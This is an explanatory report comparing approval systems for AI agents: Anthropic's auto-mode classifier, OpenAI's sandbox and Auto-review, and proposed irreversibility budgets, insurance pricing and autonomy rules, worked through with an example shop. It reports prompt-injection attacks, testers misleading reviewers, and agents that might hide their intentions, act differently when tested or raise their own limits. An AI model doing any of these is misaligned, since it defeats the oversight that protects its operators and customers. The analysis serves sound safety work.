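Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Both statements are consistent with the study, which measured people answering a stream of routine prompts, a different task from reviewing three production changes a week.

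A large enough potential loss can justify human review even when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a careful reviewer spends ten minutes on each change, at a cost of $10, and catches half of the wrong changes that the classifier has let through. If a wrong change costs $100,000, the review saves more than it costs only when the agent gets more than about 1 change in 550 wrong. If a wrong change costs $10 million, that threshold falls to about 1 in 55,000. The 50% catch rate is a guess, because nobody has measured it for careful reviewers in this setting. A company could check it by planting known errors.

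The user also knows what they agreed to, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The user can say at once whether they agreed to an action, if the prompt is clear. "Did you mean to delete the production database?" is much easier to answer correctly than a prompt that shows a line of code with an identification number in it.

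The current rules already partly do this, since by default the classifier blocks production changes that the user has not specifically authorized. A company can also mark certain commands so that Claude Code always asks a person, even in auto mode. The remaining danger is that the company marks too many commands. If people have to approve 50 production changes a day, they may treat those prompts like the others.

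### How OpenAI and Alibaba handle approval

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works by default in a sandbox, a closed-off area enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can typically change only the current project and has no network access. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox.

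Since April 2026, users have been able to leave these approvals to a second agent, OpenAI's Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

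OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the detailed rules, which differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, most edits in the project, specific commands approved in advance | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Goes to the automatic reviewer | Most other actions | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Information the reviewer gets | User's messages, standing instructions, agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
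| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| Still goes to a person | Deletion of critical folders, commands the user has marked | Permission to operate other apps on the computer |

A user of OpenAI's Codex can overrule the automatic reviewer's refusal, but only for that exact action and for one attempt. The reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block, so for the most dangerous actions it can veto a person's explicit approval. Anthropic similarly has a category of blocks that users can get around only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

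Unlike a reviewer, the sandbox works even when the agent's command looks innocent. But an agent can still destroy files inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests would have happened inside its sandbox. Claude Code can use a sandbox together with auto mode, which should be safer than either alone.

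OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's and can read files to fill in missing context. This should help it judge commands whose effect depends on a script, but reading files also exposes it to anything an attacker has written in them. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's study, but the two companies used different tests, so the figures cannot be used to tell which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

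The one direct comparison concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon after the test.

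Even without any approval system, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. Most of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Because ten tries of one attack are not independent, the rule of three should be applied to the 72 different attacks. The absence of any success among them shows only that fewer than about 4% of such attacks would work. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation before accepting the result. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks later in August that succeeded against auto mode in most of a handful of attempts.

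Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, also has an auto mode, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes the mode's review mechanism as similar to Claude Code's. Within about a year, three developers have given a model the routine approval decisions that users previously made. Only Anthropic has published a test of how well its users had made those decisions.

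## Proposed thresholds for AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly used lists to specify which agent actions need review. In 2026 several researchers proposed more general rules that would set an agent's freedom according to how much irreversible harm it could do. The evidence for these rules comes mainly from simulations and invented scenarios.

To compare the proposed thresholds, imagine a shop whose AI agent refunds 1,000 customers a day up to $80 each and emails each of them about the refund. Five customers a day also ask the agent to delete their records, which the shop can either erase at once or keep restorable for 30 days.

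### A budget for irreversible actions

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents, because many small, individually authorized steps could together commit an army to something no commander would have approved. Each action gets a score from 0 (a database query) to 1 (transmitting an order to release a weapon). When the agent's cumulative score reaches the budget the commander has set, the agent must stop until a human re-authorizes it. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use.

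Sahoo gives only examples of scores, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a table of them for pricing insurance. A committed payment scores 0.90, an email 0.80, a deletion that someone can restore 0.70 and a permanent deletion 1.00. With these scores, the shop's agent uses 1.7 of its budget per customer. Sahoo gives each drone in an invented surveillance mission a budget of 5.0, which would stop the shop's agent after every third customer. A budget of 500 would last for about 294 customers.

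The total includes correct actions as well as wrong ones, so the budget limits how much an agent can do between checks, not how often it makes mistakes. The limit is still useful if the agent gets out of control. With a budget of 500, an agent that began refunding everyone would stop after 556 refunds, at a cost of at most $44,480.

The weak point is the cap of 1 on each action's score, because Sahoo wants the scores to reflect how many people or things an action affects. A single command that permanently erased every customer's record would use 1.0 of the budget, less than two emails would use. The shop would do better to set separate budgets in dollars and in records.

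Sahoo's rules also conflict with each other. The unspent share of the budget is one of six measures of human control, and the lowest of the six determines what the agent may do. If the lowest is below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. An agent with a budget of 5.0 is therefore restricted after spending just over 2.0, even though the pause is set at 5.0. The shop's agent would refund its second customer and then could not email them. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration.

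Groups of agents also get a shared budget. The eight drones' individual budgets add up to 40, but the group's limit is 25. A company that runs many copies of one agent needs a similar group limit, because the total loss could become very large even if each copy stayed within its own limit. Sahoo also warns that an enemy could trigger the restrictions deliberately. Someone could send the shop thousands of refund requests to use up the budget and stop the agent from serving anyone else.

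### Irreversibility scores and the price of insurance

Xu and colleagues argue that companies keep human sign-off partly because agents' losses are uninsured and somebody has to be accountable for them. If an insurer could price the risk, a company could compare the premium with what it gains from automation. The researchers propose pricing each task by the customer, the assets at stake and the recorded actions, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a bank.

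Each action's irreversibility score is multiplied by a weighted sum of four other ratings: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent. Reading a file has an irreversibility of zero, so it adds no risk. The results for a whole task give a probability of loss, and with the value at stake and the policy's terms, an expected claim. The premium is then

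(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases,

where θ is a margin and λ reflects the cost of holding money against bad outcomes. In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and then updates a live database. The formula puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the expected loss at $6,453. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and a $50 charge, the premium is $12,324.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's permanent deletions is wrong and costs $12,000, so the expected claim is $12 per deletion. All the losses fall within the worst 5% of cases, so the average claim in those cases is 20 times as high, at $240. The premium before the charge is $84.60 per deletion, about seven times the expected claim. A shop that could survive a $12,000 loss would do better to go without this insurance and keep deleted records restorable.

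The same model gives a threshold for when to review, which is effectively the delegation threshold. Xu and colleagues assume that a review in customer support costs $45. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, reviewing permanent deletions pays only when more than 0.75% of them are wrong. Reviewing an $80 refund never pays, because the review would save only $40 on average even if the refund were certain to be wrong.

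They tested this on records of 1,000 real coding tasks. Intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous kind of tool affected 25.7% of tasks and left an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5%. Intervening only when it seemed worth the cost affected 18.8% of tasks and left an average loss of $3,069 in the worst 5%. Because there are no insurance claims to use, the researchers calculated the dollar losses with their own rules, so the test partly relied on the method's own assumptions. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the task classifications more than the dollar amounts.

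In a separate test on 5,000 coding records, the risk score rated a failed task riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The default formula also never gives a chance of failure below 4.7%, so an insurer would have to recalibrate it before using it for an agent that errs once in 100,000 actions.

### Assigning autonomy by kind of action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, does without a combined score. The paper concerns AI that writes, defends and tests software, but its rule works for other agents too. It asks five questions about each kind of action:

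- How serious is the harm if the action is wrong?
- Can someone undo it, and how quickly?
- Does the decision have to be faster than a competent person could review it?
- Can something independent of the agent check the result?
- Could an attacker shape the information the agent acts on, or does the action change the models and safeguards themselves?

The answers determine the most freedom the agent may have:

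| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | Quick to undo, little harm, an independent check and little exposure to attack |
| Acts within limits that a person has set | All but one of those conditions, or no time for review and either an easy undo or an independent check |
| Acts after approval | Serious harm or hard to undo, with time for review |
| Proposes only | No independent check, and either serious harm or exposure to attack |

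Some decisions always stay with people. They include changing what the system is supposed to do, changing an agent's limits, accepting the remaining risk, replacing a model and switching off a safeguard.

Here is how the scores, the drones' budget and Ghanem's rule would treat the shop's agent:

| Action | Irreversibility score | Actions that use up a budget of 5.0 | Highest level under Ghanem's rule |
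|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $80, which a program checks against the order | 0.90 | 6 | Acts within set limits |
| Email in the agent's own words | 0.80 | 7 | Proposes only |
| Restorable deletion for a logged-in customer | 0.70 | 8 | Acts within set limits |
| Permanent deletion for the same customer | 1.00 | 5 | Acts after approval |

Ghanem's rule is strictest about the email, even though its irreversibility score is lower than a refund's. No program can check whether the agent has promised something false, and the customer may have written their message to provoke a false promise. If the agent could only fill in a fixed template, the shop could let it send emails within limits. The strictness seems right, since a wrong promise can cost more than a wrong refund.

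The last column depends on judgments that others could dispute. It assumes that the program checks refunds using only the shop's own records. If customers can get a refund by lying about a broken plate, refunds are exposed to attack and drop to "acts after approval". Ghanem lets the person accountable for the system define "low" and "high", so two careful companies could apply the same rule and reach different results.

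Approval here also requires the reviewer to form a view of the case before seeing the agent's recommendation, rather than just click on a prompt.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. This report on AI safety research has more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The last, on human oversight, is that people should decide at defined points, since nobody can approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. These points depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default," so the company may relax these requirements if an agent proves reliable.

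Employers treat new employees in much the same way, and it makes sense to use evidence from real work. But the report doesn't specify how long a record must be or what error rate counts as reliable, and it doesn't explain in detail when an agent should lose autonomy. It does cite an approach from Amazon's cloud division that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under the framework, as quoted by Bengio and colleagues, organizations should define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and boundaries that the user has set. Taken literally, the trigger for irreversible actions would require the shop to approve 2,000 refunds and emails a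 day, which would take over 33 hours at a minute each. The shop can presumably decide which actions are "significant", but then the framework doesn't specify which refunds need approval.

Other official guidance is just as general. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned of failures that spread from one agent to another. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems. The US standards institute NIST recommends minimum performance thresholds and an explicit decision on whether to deploy. None of the provisions that Bengio and colleagues describe contains an error rate.

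### Where the numbers come from

All these proposals treat irreversibility as a reason for more caution, and none requires a person to approve every action. They disagree about what should give an agent more freedom. Bengio and colleagues would rely on the agent's record, Ghanem on independent checks and how easily an action can be undone, and Xu and colleagues on whether the benefit exceeds the premium and other costs. Under Sahoo's budget, even an agent with a perfect record has to stop and ask when the budget runs out.

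Most of the numbers are assumed. The budgets of 5.0 and 25 come from a made-up mission, and the irreversibility scores are defaults that Xu and colleagues tell users to override when backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo. These overrides can change a score substantially. In the earlier example, a 48-hour delay cut the average loss from a wrong deletion from $100,000 to $5,475. If the score measured the share of the loss that remains, that deletion would score about 0.05 instead of 0.70.

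*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol from a research lab at the bank Santander. The protocol scores whole jobs on four risks, such as the loss of expertise and of manual fallbacks. A score of 0.70 on any one risk, or a weighted average of 0.60, rules out full automation. The researchers acknowledge that the weights come from discussions inside the lab and that they chose 0.60 to suit their four worked examples. The examples therefore can't serve as evidence for that threshold.

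Stipulated numbers can still be useful. A speed limit is stipulated, and it makes driving more predictable and violations easy to detect. But it would be a mistake to treat a score of 0.70 as a measurement. The bank's protocol also raises a problem that rules for single actions don't cover. If the shop dismisses its refund clerks, nobody will be left to review the agent's work or take over when it fails.

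### How long a record would have to be

A company might stop requiring approval once its agents make fewer than one error in 100,000 irreversible actions. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 irreversible actions without an error. If 0.8% of the agents' actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, they would need to take 37.5 million actions in total. At 10,000 actions a day, that would take more than ten years.

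The shop's agent could complete the record sooner, in 150 days, because it takes 2,000 irreversible actions a day just by sending refunds and emails. But the record would include only about 750 deletions, enough to show at best that fewer than 1 in 250 are wrong. Recording 300,000 deletions at five a day would take 164 years. An agent could therefore have a low average error rate across all irreversible actions but a high error rate on the most harmful ones.

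Even a good agent will often fail this test. An agent that averages one error per 200,000 actions has half the error rate the shop allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 actions without an error. An agent that averages one error per million actions has a 74% chance.

The shop also has to notice the errors. Customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but few will report one that is too large. If the shop notices only half of the wrong actions, it needs 600,000 actions without a known error. It could estimate the share of errors it notices by having staff carefully check a random sample of actions.

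Finally, the record must count every action the agent proposed, including those a reviewer refused. Otherwise the shop would leave out the errors its reviewers caught, and then remove the reviewers because the agent's error rate looked low.

### Why a good record may not carry over

An agent's record is evidence about its future actions only if they resemble its past ones. The most obvious way to lose that resemblance is for the developer to replace the model. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a fault that makes 1 action in 1,000 wrong. On average, these faults alone add one error in 100,000 actions, which is the entire error rate the shop allows, however good the old version was. If the shop restarts its count after each update and updates come every three months, it needs about 3,300 irreversible actions a day to finish before the next one.

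An agent's behavior can also change without an update. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that keep information between sessions may drift from their approved behavior. They cite work in which particular experiences stored in an agent's memory weakened its safety training. They recommend monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, and saving copies of its memory that the operator can restore.

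New tasks pose a similar problem. A year of refunding broken plates shows little about how an agent will handle a product recall or a customer who has died. If 1% of next year's cases are unfamiliar and the agent gets 1 in 1,000 of those wrong, that again adds one error per 100,000 cases overall.

Hostile inputs are worse because attackers adapt to the agent's behavior. Once someone finds wording that gets an undeserved refund, they can use it a thousand times and share it. A year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried hard. Attackers may also target the reviewer. Google DeepMind researchers, whom Bengio and colleagues cite, expect attacks that wear reviewers out with prompts or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

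The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a practical problem for safety tests today. A record from real customers is better evidence than a laboratory test, but the agent builds that record while people approve its actions, and the shop then uses it to justify removing the approval. An agent that behaved well only because someone was checking would have the same record as one that could be trusted alone.

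Running many copies of an agent builds up a record faster, but the copies may all share a fault, as cars that run the same software can. An insurer can't average out the resulting losses by covering more customers, because the fault affects all of them together. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update raises the average loss per customer from $100 to $10,000. The expected loss is $199 per customer. Xu and colleagues' formula implies that the standard deviation of the average loss stays near $985 however many customers the insurer has. They conclude that such faults require coverage limits, reinsurance or a public guarantee.

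### Making less depend on the record

A company can deal with some of these problems by releasing each new version in stages, though it is likely to miss rare faults. If the shop uses a new model for 10% of its customers, the model takes 3,000 irreversible actions in 15 days. A fault that makes 1 action in 1,000 wrong has a 95% chance of appearing in that time, and the shop can go back to the old model if someone notices. A fault that affects 1 action in 20,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing.

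Simulation can provide the missing test cases. Before any customer is involved, the shop could run 300,000 past cases through a new version on a disposable copy of its systems. It could also add thousands of deletions, recalls and attempted frauds, which are too rare in real use to test adequately. The results could mislead if the invented cases don't resemble real ones or if the agent can tell them apart, so the shop should compare the results with its first weeks of real data.

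Independent checks reduce the evidence required much more. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions and a separate check misses 1 error in 100, only one action in 100,000 is wrong and gets through. The shop could establish these rates with about 3,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the check. As with nuclear safety devices, this works only if the two fail independently, and Ghanem explains why two AI models often won't. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public data, and some are built from the same earlier model, so the checker may miss an error for the same reason the agent made it.

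Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the checker misses 1 in 100 planted errors but 1 in 10 of the agent's own, the ratio is 10, and one action in 10,000 is wrong and gets through. Every update to either model requires a new measurement. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a much smaller reduction than independence would give. Ordinary programs that check a fixed rule, such as whether a refund exceeds the price paid, are better checkers for an AI agent because they don't share its training.

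A cap on losses works regardless of the agent's record. If a shop limits refunds to $50,000 a day, the agent can't pay out more than that, whether the cause is a bad update, a new kind of fraud or a thousand copies making the same mistake. The shop can confirm this by testing the cap, without trials of the agent. A cap on the number of emails gives less protection, since a single message can reveal another customer's address.

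### A number or a fixed list

The alternative to a threshold is a list of actions that nobody may delegate to an agent, however good its record. The official guidance, which calls for approval of irreversible actions, is close to this approach. Even advocates of scores keep some absolute rules. Sahoo would prohibit autonomous agents in nuclear decisions, and Ghanem would always leave certain decisions to people.

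The main argument for a list of actions reserved for humans is that it is hard to manipulate. The delegation threshold depends on guesses about the loss and the reviewer's catch rate, so a company that wants to remove an approval step can usually find an estimate that allows it. An auditor can easily check whether an agent ever had permission to erase backups, but not whether its error rate is below one in 100,000. A list also works from the first day, before the agent has a track record, and it protects against losses that a company could not survive, for which an average means little. Some people will want a person to decide even if the agent makes mistakes less often, much as many want driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers.

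Supporters of numerical thresholds can reply that a list gives little protection if tired reviewers approve nearly everything. Lists also tend to name commands, but the harm depends on the circumstances. The coding tests by Xu and colleagues give some support to this point, since intervening on dangerous kinds of tools affected more tasks and prevented less loss. A better list would name outcomes, such as losing the last copy of a record, but a program would then have to recognize them.

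The case for reserving a list of actions for humans is strongest for actions that change the safeguards themselves. If the shop's agent could raise its own refund limit, the $80 cap would not constrain it. A low error rate on refunds would not justify giving the agent that power. An error-rate threshold works better for the refunds themselves, because they are small and frequent, the shop can count the mistakes, and a person who approved 1,000 of them a day would soon stop reading them.

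Permanent deletions are harder to classify. They are irreversible, but no single deletion would be catastrophic, and an agent could in principle become better at them than the shop's staff. However, at only five deletions a day, the agent would need 164 years to show that it is reliable enough, while a person could check each day's requests in ten minutes, spending two minutes on each.
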